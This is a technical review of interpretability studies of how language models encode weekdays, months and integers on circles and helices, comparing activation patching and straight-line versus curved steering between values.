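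They conclude that Mistral treats the plane as a two-dimensional representation with the day encoded in the angle. If so, each answer should occupy a sector that widens outwards from near the centre. For a duration of two days, writing a point at Monday's angle should give "Wednesday" at a radius of either 0.5 or 1.5. Increasing the duration by a day should leave the sectors in place and move every answer on by one day. The five-day map is a weak test, however, because Mistral correctly answers only two of the seven ordinary prompts with that duration, compared with all seven for two days and six each for three and four.

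The sectors can't continue all the way to the centre, because all 100 angles describe the same activation at radius 0, and the model must give the same answer for all of them. The logits also change continuously as the point moves, so if the sectors for several days come close together near the centre, those days must have nearly equal logits there. A map that shows only the day with the highest logit doesn't show this, because it uses the same colour however small the lead is.

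If the later layers score each day by how far a point in the plane extends in that day's direction, a point at radius r and angle θ gives day k the score r cos(θ − θₖ). The highest-scoring day then depends only on the angle, at any radius above zero, and its lead over the other days is proportional to r. Seven linear detectors, one for each day, would therefore be enough to produce the sectors without calculating an angle. The sweep supports the claim that direction within the plane determines the day, but it can't distinguish a mechanism that works with angles from one that compares seven scores.

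Under both mechanisms, moving along a chord should produce answers in order, with weak support for those in the middle. Along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, the model should treat the point as Monday, then briefly as Tuesday and Wednesday, and then as Thursday. In the simple scoring model, Tuesday still scores highest at its own angle, but its margin is only a quarter of what it would be on the circle. Tuesday and Wednesday score equally at the halfway point. The line between opposite months passes through the centre, so the answer should jump from one to the other with no stable months in between.

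These predictions apply only to the plane. In the sweep, the rest of the activation was an average that favoured no day, but linear interpolation between two natural activations also changes the rest. Near the centre, the plane carries little information about the day, so even weak information elsewhere in the activation could determine the answer.

The sweep is also relevant to overwrites that accidentally leave the circle. If radius matters little, many activations off the circle will produce ordinary-looking answers. For instance, adding the vector that moves Monday exactly to Tuesday would move Wednesday to radius 1.86, but the resulting point would still be closest to Wednesday's angle. The model should then answer as if the day were Wednesday, and an analyst looking only at the answer could not tell that the point had moved far outside the circle. The researchers separately studied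 whether natural phrases, such as "very late on Monday", can also put a point between two weekdays.

### Using the plane found by the autoencoder

The circular probe can produce a circle even when the activations don't contain one, because its training labels lie on a circle and a linear map with enough input dimensions can rearrange points considerably. If the seven days pointed in seven unrelated directions, a linear map of the full activation could still place them around a circle in calendar order, or in any other order. Restricting the probe to five components reduces this freedom, especially for the twelve months, but leaves much of it for the seven days.

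Engels and colleagues also tried the plane in which their autoencoder's weekday cluster for layer 8 of Mistral had formed a circle. When they projected the activations from the weekday prompts into that plane, the days again formed a circle. They then trained a probe within the plane and used it to repeat the intervention.

Within a fixed plane, a linear map can rotate, stretch, skew or reflect the points, but it can't change their order around the centre except to reverse it, so the calendar order must already be there. The autoencoder had learned its dictionary without day labels or these prompts.

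The researchers compared this probe with two others in layers 6 to 10: a circular probe trained separately for each layer, and the circular probe from layer 8 applied unchanged to its neighbours. These are the average logit differences they give for layers 8 and 6:

| Probe | Used at layer 8 | Used at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Circular probe trained at layer 8 | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| Probe in the autoencoder's plane | −2.01 | −2.32 |

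At layer 8, the autoencoder's plane does slightly worse than the ordinary probe. Its difference of −2.01 makes the target answer about seven times as probable as the original, compared with 13 times for the probe. At layer 6, the autoencoder's plane does better than the probe, and its effect is larger than at layer 8. The probe's difference there is 0.029, almost exactly the zero expected when the model has no information about the starting day. Patching with the probe still erases the original day, because it replaces the rest of the activation with an average, but the day it writes in has almost no effect on the model's answer.

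The authors suggest that the autoencoder may have found features that are "more 'true' (or at least more robust)" than those of their probe. The result fits that view, but it also fits a more modest explanation, in which the ordinary probe relies on details of layer 8 that help it match the labels but don't carry over to layer 6. Both probes write points on a circle that the model can use at layer 8, so success at one layer doesn't identify the plane the model itself uses. Testing the same plane at neighbouring layers is a stricter check, since the residual stream carries much of its content forward.

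## Writing a chosen number onto the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark adapted the weekday experiment to numbers. They calculated where a number should lie on an ideal curve and wrote that point into the model. The curve combines a linear part with several periodic parts, so an overwrite can easily change some parts and leave the others unchanged.

The test was addition, with prompts ending in "a+b=" for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, solved 80.5% of these problems, Pythia-6.9B solved 77.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B solved 98.0%. All three models treat each of these numbers, and each sum, as a single token. The detailed analysis covers GPT-J, whose MLPs are simpler than Llama's.

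### Repeating patterns in the activations

The helix hypothesis came from two observations about GPT-J's activations after its first layer. First, a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves and measures the strength of each period, showed strong peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 across the numbers from 0 to 360. A period of 10 means part of the activation repeats every ten numbers, as the last digit does, and a period of 2 separates even numbers from odd ones. Second, the first principal component rises almost linearly from 0 to 99. When the researchers included larger numbers, this component jumped at 100, so the model seems to represent three-digit numbers differently. They fitted the helix only to numbers below 100.

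The Fourier peaks are weaker evidence than they look. The period-2 peak disappeared when the researchers added one more number to the set. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, and also in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, which involves no model.

Fu and colleagues tested whether these peaks mean that a number's last digit can be recovered from its embedding, the vector a network assigns to a token before any processing. They trained several small networks on the same text and used a linear classifier to predict the digit. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 85 for a transformer. For an LSTM, an older type of network, it did no better than chance, although the LSTM's period-10 signal was stronger. A peak shows only that the average embedding differs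 between, for example, numbers ending in 3 and numbers ending in 4. If individual numbers are scattered widely around those averages, the groups overlap. Fu and colleagues prove that the peak is necessary for a linear classifier to succeed, but not sufficient.

Large language models generally pass this test. In the same study, models with up to 671 billion parameters gave near-perfect results for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues recovered integers from embeddings more accurately with a probe built from sine waves than with a linear one, though the sine-wave probe did poorly on OLMo 2 32B. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues applied such probes to the activations inside six models and usually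 recovered the number with over 90% accuracy. But a probe can recover information that the model never uses, so the case for the helix depends mainly on patching.

### Fitting the helix

The formula for the activation of a number a is

h_a = C B(a)ᵀ, with

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)].

The matrix C has one column for each of the nine entries. The first column gives the direction of the line, and each of the four pairs after it gives the plane and size of a circle. The researchers added period 100 because it was strong in the spectrum and because people write numbers in base 10. For whole numbers, sin(2πa/2) is always zero, so the period-2 circle reduces to a single coordinate, which is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones.

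To find C, they reduced the activations at the token for a to 100 principal components, used linear regression to predict those components from B(a), and converted the result back to full size. Engels and colleagues' circular probe instead mapped activations to positions, and had a lot of freedom to rearrange the seven days. Here, the regression has to reproduce the activations for a hundred numbers from only nine functions, so the fitted points would be far from the real ones if the activations didn't vary with these periods.

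The patching test uses pairs of prompts that differ in the first number, such as "34+12=" and "61+12=". For this pair, the researchers run the model on the second prompt, replace the whole activation at "61" with the fitted helix point for 34, and measure how much the logit for "46" rises. They average this rise over 100 pairs that the model answers correctly. A higher score is better, unlike in the weekday experiment.

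They compared the helix with four other replacements:

- the real activation for 34
- the first nine principal components of that activation
- a fit with the same circles but no line
- a polynomial fit, using the powers of a from 1 to 9.

They repeated the test on five other tasks. These are the scores for GPT-J, each from the layer where that replacement worked best:

| Task | Helix | Circles only | Nine components | Polynomial | Real activation |
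|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| a − 23 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| a × 1.5 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| a mod 2 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

For addition, the helix point has 86% of the effect of the real activation, compared with 73% for the nine principal components. The principal components preserve more of the activation's variance than any other nine dimensions could, but the helix preserves more of what the model uses to add. The polynomial fails because a curve of degree nine changes direction at most eight times, too few to follow a wave of period 10, which changes direction about twenty times between 0 and 99.

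The evidence is much weaker for the line than for the circles. Leaving out the line lowers the addition score only from 7.21 to 6.83. This is unsurprising, because the period-100 circle already gives every number from 0 to 99 its own position. The line's direction in the fit also overlaps with one of that circle's directions.

PCA does better than the helix on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. On division, even the polynomial does as well as the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that number activations may contain further structure that these tasks use, and limit their main claim to addition. In Pythia and Llama, the helix and the circles also beat PCA and the polynomial on addition for most fitted parameter counts.

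### Checks on the fit

The fit has nine adjustable coefficients for each component, so it might have memorised the numbers instead of capturing a pattern. To rule this out, the researchers fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in the points it predicted for the other 20%. The helix and the circles still beat PCA. This is the most convincing check, because the formula alone determines where an unseen number goes.

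They also shuffled the numbers before fitting, so that each activation had the wrong label. Patching in the resulting "helix" had no useful effect, which means the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just any arrangement. The main test gave similar results for the second number in the sum, b, as for the first.

The researchers also checked the curve for gaps. They fitted a period-100 circle without the numbers ending in 3 and then projected those numbers into its plane. Each landed roughly where it should, with 93 between 89 and 95.

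Removing only the helix dimensions from the activation harmed addition about as much as removing the whole activation. Addition therefore depends on something in this subspace, but neither this ablation nor a high IIA shows what shape the points in it form.

### From two helices to their sum

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add using the Clock algorithm, a name from work on small networks. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helix points for a and b to the final token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine the angles on each circle, like moving a clock hand b steps on from a, to produce the helix point for a + b. MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that point into logits. The main evidence is that patching a fitted helix point for the sum into the final token worked better at some layers than patching in 27 principal components. The researchers could not isolate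 the step that combines the angles. The fit for the sum was less effective in Llama, which they suspect uses other methods as well.

They suggest that circles are useful for tolerating small errors. In GPT-J's activations, they found a line that fits the numbers almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997. But when they added numbers by adding their positions on this line, fewer than 20% of the sums up to 100 were correct. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that a slight error gives the wrong answer, whereas on the period-10 circle they are 36° apart.

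GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with this. Its wrong answers are 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. An answer that is off by 10 has the same parity as the correct answer and the same position on the circles of period 5 and 10, so only the line and the period-100 circle can distinguish the two.

### Points that match no integer

The patching tests use only points that stand for whole numbers, but a straight-line move or a partial swap can produce points that don't. The following examples are calculated for an ideal helix whose circles all have radius 1, and no one has measured them in a model.

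Halfway between the activations for a and b, the line is at the average, (a + b)/2. On the circle of period T, the chord formula puts the midpoint at

cos(π(b − a)/T) × the point for (a + b)/2.

If the cosine is 1, the circle agrees with the line. If it is 0, the midpoint is at the centre of the circle, and if it is negative, the midpoint is on the opposite side. Since the cosine depends on T, the parts of the helix can disagree:

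| Part of the helix | Between 20 and 30 | Between 20 and 25 | Between 20 and 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 25 | 22.5 | 20.5 |
| Period 100 | 25 (radius 0.95) | 22.5 (radius 0.99) | 20.5 (radius 1.00) |
| Period 10 | ends in 0 (radius 1) | centre | between endings 0 and 1 (radius 0.95) |
| Period 5 | multiple of 5 (radius 1) | multiple of 5 (radius 1) | between remainders 0 and 1 (radius 0.81) |
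| Parity | even | neither | neither |

Halfway between 20 and 30, the line and the period-100 circle match 25, but the last digit is still 0 and the parity is still even, a combination no integer has. The period-10, period-5 and parity parts don't change during the move because 20 and 30 share them.

A model could, for example, resolve the conflict by ignoring the line and scoring each number by how well it matches on each circle and on parity, added up with equal weights. At the halfway point, 20 and 30 both score 3.90 and 25 scores −0.05. The answer would then jump from 20 to 30 without passing through the numbers between. For 25 to score highest, the period-100 circle would need about 86 times the weight of each other part.

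The midpoint between 20 and 25 is ambiguous but not contradictory. It lies at the centre of the period-10 circle and its parity coordinate is zero, but it still matches a multiple of 5 near 22.5. By the same scoring, 20 and 25 tie, and 15 and 30 score slightly lower. The parity coordinate falls to zero even between neighbours such as 20 and 21, so a short chord is less safe here than on the weekday circle.

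An analyst who tested only the midpoint between certain pairs of numbers would wrongly conclude that straight-line moves work for numbers. Halfway between 20 and 40, for example, the linear part is at 30 and every other part also matches 30, though at a radius of 0.81 on the period-100 circle. A quarter of the way along, the linear part is at 25 but the last digit is still 0. The parts all agree at the midpoint only if the two numbers are 20 or 40 apart.

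Partial swaps cause similar conflicts. Suppose an analyst copies only the period-10 circle from 47 into the activation for 23. The last digit is now 7, so the remainder after division by 5 should be 2, but the period-5 circle still has 23's remainder of 3. The line and the period-100 circle also remain at 23. Also copying the period-5 and parity parts removes the first conflict, and the result is close to 27, which is 14.4° from 23 on the period-100 circle. But 17 is only slightly farther, at 21.6°. Swapping all nine coordinates removes every conflict and gives the point for 47.

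### Changing some of the circles

Whether a partial swap must create a conflict depends on how the model splits a number into parts. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue that models use a separate circle for each decimal digit. Under this scheme, 370 to 379 share one position on the tens circle, whereas each has its own position on the period-100 circle. Digits can occur in any combination, so changing one digit's circle always gives another valid number.

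In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, probes for the separate digits recovered the whole number about 91% of the time in base 10, but no more than about 20% of the time in most other bases. Llama's errors also fit a digit-by-digit code. When it added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100.

They then tried to change one digit. On prompts such as "375+0=", they flipped the sign of both coordinates of a digit's circle at layer 3. This half-turn should add 5 to the digit, modulo 10, so applying it to the tens should turn 375 into 325. The answer was exactly right in 10% of cases for the tens and 15% for the units and hundreds. About half of the answers were close, for instance with the changed digit off by one. A linear intervention aimed at a specific number succeeded less than 1% of the time.

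The digit circles therefore affect the answer but don't fully control it. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may have other representations of the number or may have moved some information elsewhere before layer 3. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix could also explain the low rate of exact answers, because on the helix, adding 5 to the last digit should also flip the parity and turn the period-100 circle by 18°. The experiment can't separate these explanations, partly because the researchers multiplied the reversed coordinates by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. This scaling put the patched points far outside the natural circle.

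Feucht and colleagues worked on the sum instead of the inputs. They wrote a chosen total onto six circles at once, with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, at the final token in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. On small additions, this moved the average output towards the chosen total, but they too had to exaggerate the change, making each circle's radius ten times its original size. On month questions, for which the model uses the same circles, the results varied a lot between prompts, and the method largely failed on some, such as "three months after January".

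A subspace swap did not need this enlargement. Replacing the sum in one addition prompt with the sum from another, within a 16-dimensional subspace found by DAS, made the model give the predicted answer in 96.6% of cases. The swap transfers everything in those 16 dimensions from a natural activation, including anything the six circles leave out. Kantamneni and Tegmark avoid the need for enlargement by replacing the whole activation, as in the weekday experiment.

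In one ablation on the month task, Feucht and colleagues switched off two neurons in layer 18 that write the parity of the sum. Losing this one part moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours, which have the opposite parity. This blurs the answer, as one would expect for the midpoint between two neighbouring numbers.

### Interpolating between numbers

Several studies have moved number activations in a straight line, but not to write a chosen number. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, added a vector that pointed towards larger numbers and counted a success whenever the model's answer increased. This is good evidence that a direction for size affects the output, but it doesn't show that the edit can produce a specific number, since a change from 20 to 30 would count as much as a change from 20 to 21.

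Štefánik and colleagues came closer to interpolation in the strict sense. When a model got a multiplication or division wrong, they mixed its activation h with a vector e for the correct answer:

αh + (1 − α)e.

This corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors, depending on the model and layer. The researchers had optimised the vector e until their sine-wave probe read the correct number from it, so e was not a natural activation. They report only the results for the best α in each setting. The experiment shows that moving the activation towards a target can help, but not which numbers the model would output along the way.

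The closest thing to a chord test is in *The Shape of Beliefs* by Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026). They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution, and the model learned to predict further numbers with about the right mean and spread. As the mean went from 300 to 700, the activations followed a curve. The researchers then moved activations in a straight line from the centroid for 300 towards the one for 700. When the predictions averaged 500, they were spread much more widely than in the original distributions. Moving along the curve kept the spread closer to the correct value. This curve represents the model's estimate of an average, not a single integer, so the result doesn't show what happens inside the helix.

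Bhalla and colleagues interpolated between centroids of nearby values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, and Wurgaft and colleagues compared straight and curved paths between more distant ones. None of these studies reports a chord test on the helix, in which researchers move an activation in a straight line from one integer to another and record the model's answer at each step. Moving from 20 to 30 would be particularly informative. If the helix's linear component controls the answer, the model's answer should pass through the numbers in between, but if the short-period circles dominate, it should switch directly from 20 to 30.

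## Moving between two values along a line and along a curve

Moving along a straight line has been tested for weekdays and months, but not for numbers. Wurgaft and colleagues moved an activation from one day's centroid to another's in 50 steps, once along a straight line and once along a curve through the days in between, and recorded the probability the model gave each day at every step. Probability often jumped from the first day to the last along the straight line, but shifted through the intermediate days in order along the curve.

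The straight line's path across the inside of the circle does not fully explain this jump, because a flat circle would not by itself produce it between any two weekdays. The jump is therefore also evidence about the parts of the activation outside the circle's plane.

### Fitting a curve to the activations

The prompts ask questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and add between one and seven days or months, which gives 49 weekday prompts and 84 month prompts. The researchers changed the activation at the prompt's last token in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, about three layers before the output. The model has largely computed the answer by then, so these interventions change the answer rather than the starting day, which Engels and colleagues overwrote. Each centroid is the average activation over the seven prompts that share an answer.

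To draw the curve, the researchers reduced the activations to 64 principal components and joined the centroids with a cubic spline, a chain of short polynomial curves that meet smoothly. The spline passes through every centroid and interpolates between them. For weekdays and months, it closes into a loop.

They call moving along this curve "manifold steering". They tested all 42 ordered pairs of different weekdays and 50 randomly chosen pairs of months. For each pair, they ran both paths on the same 16 randomly chosen prompts and averaged the model's outputs at each step.

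### A second curve for the outputs

To judge whether an output looks natural, the researchers needed to compare probability distributions. They reduced each weekday output to eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words combined. The Hellinger distance between two such distributions p and q is

d_H(p, q) = √(½ Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²).

The Hellinger distance between two probability distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Since the probabilities in each distribution sum to 1, their square roots are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1. The Hellinger distance is the ordinary distance between two such points divided by √2.

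The researchers averaged the unaltered model's outputs for each correct answer and fitted a second closed curve, called the behaviour curve, through the averages. This curve runs through the days in calendar order because the model gives most of the remaining probability to the days next to its answer. When it answers "Monday", for example, those days are Sunday and Tuesday.

Before steering anything, they checked whether distances along the two curves match. The correlation was 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. It fell to 0.89 and 0.53 when they measured the activation distances in a straight line instead.

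The high correlations are less surprising than they look, because any two loops that pass through the seven days in the same order, with roughly even gaps, will have similar distances between days along them. Most of the points in the weekday comparison also come from the splines, because the researchers added 84 interpolated points, four for each pair of days, to the seven centroids. The low correlations for straight-line distances are more informative, for a reason explained below.

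### What the model answered along each path

The researchers call the jump on the straight path "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of words that aren't days or months was higher than that of any single day or month. In Goodfire's interactive version of the weekday experiment, the straight path sometimes makes the model predict words that aren't days. On the curved path, probability moved steadily from each day to the next.

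To put a number on the difference, Wurgaft and colleagues compared the output p at each step with the nearest point q on the behaviour curve, using the Bhattacharyya distance

−ln Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) = −ln(1 − d_H²).

This value is 0 when the output lies exactly on the curve and grows as the overlap shrinks. They summed the 50 values for each path and called the total the path's cumulative energy, following a machine learning convention of assigning high energy to unlikely states. A lower total means the model's outputs stayed closer to its ordinary ones.

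| Task | Energy along the curve | Energy along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight path scores worse on every task, by a factor of about 2.8 on average, but the totals for weekdays are small in absolute terms. If a natural output puts all its probability on one day, an output split equally between Monday and Thursday would be 0.35 from the nearest natural one. The straight path's total of 0.93 equals fewer than three such steps out of 50, so most of the path must produce fairly ordinary outputs.

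The energy also doesn't show whether the model passes through the days in order. If the output switched from a normal "Monday" to a normal "Thursday" in one step, the energy would be close to zero, because both outputs are on the behaviour curve. The total measures how far the outputs are from that curve, and for how many steps. The evidence that the straight path skips days comes instead from the probabilities plotted at each step.

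### Starting from the outputs

The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a path along the behaviour curve, for example from a typical "Thursday" output through Friday and Saturday to Sunday, and searched for activations that would make the model produce it. The search began on the straight line between the two centroids and could adjust the first 32 principal components, but it didn't use the fitted activation curve.

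The optimised paths bent towards that curve. The researchers measured the match with an R² score, which is 1 if the path lies exactly on the curve. For weekdays, the optimised paths scored 0.77 and straight lines 0.42. For months, the scores were 0.75 and 0.32.

The test is fair in that the search started from the straight line and had no built-in preference for the curve. However, the target outputs include a typical "Friday" and a typical "Saturday", and an obvious way to produce these is to move the activation close to their centroids, which are on the curve. The score also ignores any movement outside the few dimensions that the curve occupies. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model's answers depend on the activation passing near the intermediate centroids, but weaker evidence about the shape of the path between them.

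### Why a flat circle doesn't predict the jump

If the days lie on a flat circle and the remaining layers score each day by how far the activation extends in that day's direction, Tuesday and Wednesday score slightly higher than the other days at the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday.

The prediction changes if each day also has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. The activation halfway along the line then contains half of Monday's direction, half of Thursday's and none of Tuesday's or Wednesday's. The output is a blend of Monday and Thursday, and the most likely answer switches directly from Monday to Thursday along the line.

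The table gives calculated, not measured, probabilities at the halfway point under each assumption. The calculation includes only the seven days. It scales their scores so that each day's centroid gives that day a probability of 96%, then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, as language models do.

| Day | Flat circle | One direction per day |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 9% | 41% |
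| Tuesday | 40% | 4% |
| Wednesday | 40% | 4% |
| Thursday | 9% | 41% |
| Friday, Saturday and Sunday together | 3% | 11% |

The jumps that Wurgaft and colleagues found look like the right-hand column. But the activations may well contain both a circle and something specific to each day, since seven centroids can span six dimensions and a circle needs only two.

It takes surprisingly little of the second part to produce a jump. Let each centroid be a point on a circle of radius 1 plus a step of length a in that day's own direction, and let the model score a day by the dot product of the activation with its centroid. Halfway between Monday and Thursday, the scores are

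Tuesday: ½(cos 51.4° + cos 102.9°) = 0.20

Monday: ½(1 + cos 154.3° + a²) = 0.05 + a²/2.

Wednesday ties with Tuesday, and Thursday with Monday. The endpoints rank highest once a² exceeds 0.30, when a is just over half the circle's radius. At that point, the top two principal components would still account for 86% of the variance between the centroids, and plotting them would show a perfect circle. An analyst looking at this plot could wrongly predict that a straight line would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday, because the plot leaves out the other 14% of the variance.

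The distance correlations also suggest that the centroids don't lie in a plane. On a flat, evenly spaced circle, straight-line distances would correlate at about 0.98 with distances around the circle. If the days had only their own directions, any two days would be equally far apart in a straight line. If straight-line distance grows steadily over the first step and then stops growing, the correlation falls to roughly 0.73 for weekdays and 0.58 for months. The measured correlations were 0.89 for weekdays and 0.53 for months. This comparison is rough, because uneven spacing could also lower the correlations and the researchers' set of points was less regular than the calculation assumes.

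Probability also jumped along the straight line in the letters and ages tasks, where the centroids lie on open curves. If those curves were nearly straight, the line would pass close to the intermediate values. For ages, however, the correlation with straight-line distance was only 0.36, compared with 0.999 along the curve. Jumps can therefore occur without a cycle, whenever a curve keeps turning into new dimensions.

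The calculation is limited because the model still runs about three layers after the intervention, so its output isn't a simple linear function of the activation. The probability that shifts to words other than days also doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because in both, the leading day's score falls towards the middle of the path while the scores of unrelated words can stay the same.

The jumps and Engels and colleagues' finding that the angle in the plane determines the day could both hold if the circle determines the answer when everything outside the plane is neutral, but can be outweighed near the centre when it isn't. Their sweep, in an earlier layer of a different model, held everything outside the plane at its average, so any directions specific to individual days couldn't affect the result.

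Repeating the straight-line experiment at layer 28 in two parts could test this. The first part would move only the two coordinates in the circle's plane, with all other coordinates at their averages, and the second would move only those other coordinates. If the explanation is right, Tuesday and Wednesday should lead in the first part, and the jump should appear in the second.

### What the comparison builds in

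The researchers read the order of the weekdays and months from the data by sorting the centroids by their angle in the top two principal components. They used the labels only to group prompts with the same answer, although they did choose a curve that closes into a loop. For letters and ages, they supplied the order themselves, so manifold steering might work in those cases only because they did.

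A stronger objection is that the spline passes through every centroid. When the curved path from Monday to Thursday reaches the Tuesday centroid, the inserted activation is the average for prompts whose answer is Tuesday, so we should expect the model to say "Tuesday". The order of the answers along the curve therefore follows almost automatically from how the researchers built it. The experiment's additional finding is that probability passes smoothly from one day to the next between centroids.

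Even this may depend on the layer. Gupta and colleagues steered around the weekday loop and found a smooth response at layer 28 but a step-like one at layer 2.

Wurgaft and colleagues compare the spline only with the direct line, so their results don't show whether the benefit comes from the exact curve or from visiting the intermediate days. A path of short straight segments from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and then Thursday would test this, because it would visit the same centroids without curving between them. If it scored as well as the spline, the exact curve would hardly matter.

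The straight path overwrites all 4,096 numbers in the activation, while the curved path overwrites only the 64 principal components and keeps the rest of the prompt's activation. This difference shouldn't matter for weekdays, because the activations of 49 prompts can vary in at most 48 independent directions. Components fitted to those prompts therefore capture all of the variation, and the rest is identical for every prompt. With 84 month prompts, a little variation can remain outside the 64 components.

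The energy score has its own bias, because it defines "natural" as close to a single curve through the average outputs. The curve runs between Tuesday and Wednesday, so a mixture of those two days counts as natural even if no prompt produces it. The score also treats a mixture of Monday and Thursday as unnatural, even if the model produces that mixture on some prompt.

One of the authors' own experiments shows that ordinary outputs can lie off such a curve. They asked Llama 3.1 70B about additions of up to 20 days and grouped the centroids by the size of the addition. The model was less certain about larger additions, and the groups formed several separate circles, arranged roughly like the rings of a curved tube. Steering around each of the first three rings still took the model through the days in order, with the probability more widely spread on the rings for larger additions. A single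 curve averages over these differences, so an output that the model produces normally can be some distance from it.

### Finding a path without labels

Fitting a spline requires a centroid for each value and a decision about whether the values form a loop. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both requirements. Their method looks for a geodesic, the shortest path between two points under a chosen measure of distance. With ordinary distance, this is a straight line. If distance instead reflects how much the model's output changes, a short step that greatly changes the output counts as long, and the shortest path may bend to avoid it.

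Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of distance in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. They argue that when a softmax turns a representation directly into probabilities, the natural geometry is that of the resulting distributions rather than the representation's own coordinates.

Calculating such distances exactly is slow, so Oozeer and colleagues trained a small network to approximate them. It compresses each activation to a few numbers, seven for weekdays, so that the distances between compressed activations match the Hellinger distances between the corresponding outputs. Training requires a list of the seven day names but no labels matching each prompt to its answer. The researchers then started with a straight path and adjusted its steps to minimize its total length in the compressed space.

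They tested the method on the same four tasks, at the same layer, using the version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions. These are the weekday results:

| Measure | Straight line | Spline | Learned path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 0.0085 |
| Steps at which the most probable word is a day | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| Average probability of the target day at the end | 5% | 5% | 20% |
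| Pairs in which the target is the most probable word at the end | 29% | 29% | 76% |

The learned path also had the lowest energy for months, at 0.046, compared with 0.112 for the straight line and 0.115 for the spline. It had the highest energy for letters and ages, with 0.53 for ages compared with 0.19 for the straight line. The researchers suggest that the straight line and the spline have lower energy in these two cases partly because they barely move the model away from its starting output.

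Wurgaft and colleagues found a clear advantage for the spline over the straight line on weekdays. The near tie here is only weak evidence against that finding, because the shape of a path can matter only if the intervention changes the answer, and here it mostly didn't. Even at the end of the path, where both methods insert the target day's centroid, the model gave that day a probability of only 5%.

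The likely reason is that Oozeer and colleagues confined both the straight line and the spline to 64 principal components and left the rest of the prompt's activation in place. They used 21 wordings of each of the 49 weekday questions, or 1,029 prompts in all. With that many prompts, 64 components no longer capture all of the variation, so the part left in place may still push the model toward the original answer.

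This also makes the learned path's success hard to interpret, because the path replaced the whole activation. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. When they trained 15 versions of their network that worked within the 64 components, none steered the weekday answers better than the straight line did. They did not test the kind of straight line Wurgaft and colleagues had used, which replaces the whole activation. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the path's shape and how much from replacing more of the activation.

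The researchers tested how well their small network approximates the exact distances. For weekdays, they calculated the exact distances through the model's last layers, and the resulting paths differed from those found with the network by an average of only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. This supports the approximation, but both searches start from the same straight line, so they would also agree closely if neither moved far from it.

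Oozeer and colleagues also question whether the spline follows the activations. They plotted paths from Sunday to Wednesday over the activations of individual prompts and observed that both the straight line and the spline leave the cloud of points, while a learned path stays within it. The spline passes through the centroids, so it must leave the cloud somewhere between them. A smooth curve through seven averages therefore need not pass through regions where real activations occur.

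However, the plot is weak evidence because it shows only one pair of days in two dimensions. A path that looks separate from the cloud in those dimensions may be close to it in others, or the reverse. The learned path also comes from a version of the method trained on distances between activations instead of outputs. That version was among those that failed to steer the model, so staying inside the cloud was evidently not enough to change the answer.

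### Curvature in other concepts

Days and months are unusual because they have a known order against which researchers can check a path. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours such as power-seeking, for which nobody knows the right curve in advance. They trained neural networks to model the surface on which the activations lie, then compared the distance between two points along the surface with the straight-line distance. A ratio of 1 between these distances means the surface is flat between the two points.

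On an ideal circle, the ratio of arc length to straight-line distance is 1.03 between neighbouring weekdays, 1.38 between Monday and Thursday, and 1.57, the maximum, between opposite months. The average over random pairs of points is about 1.17. For four behaviours, Raval and colleagues found many pairs with ratios well above 1, and the amount of distortion varied by behaviour.

Their steering method adds products of the activation's coordinates as extra coordinates, finds the main directions of variation in this larger space, and moves in a straight line there. The movement follows a curve when translated back into an ordinary activation, although the method doesn't fit a curve through labelled points.

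On artificial data, the benefit of curved steering depended on the curvature. The researchers placed two groups of points on patches of a sphere and varied its radius. On a large, nearly flat sphere, straight and curved steering did about equally well. As the sphere shrank, straight steering pushed points further from the surface. On the most strongly curved spheres, points moved by curved steering ended up about a third as far from the surface as those moved by straight steering.

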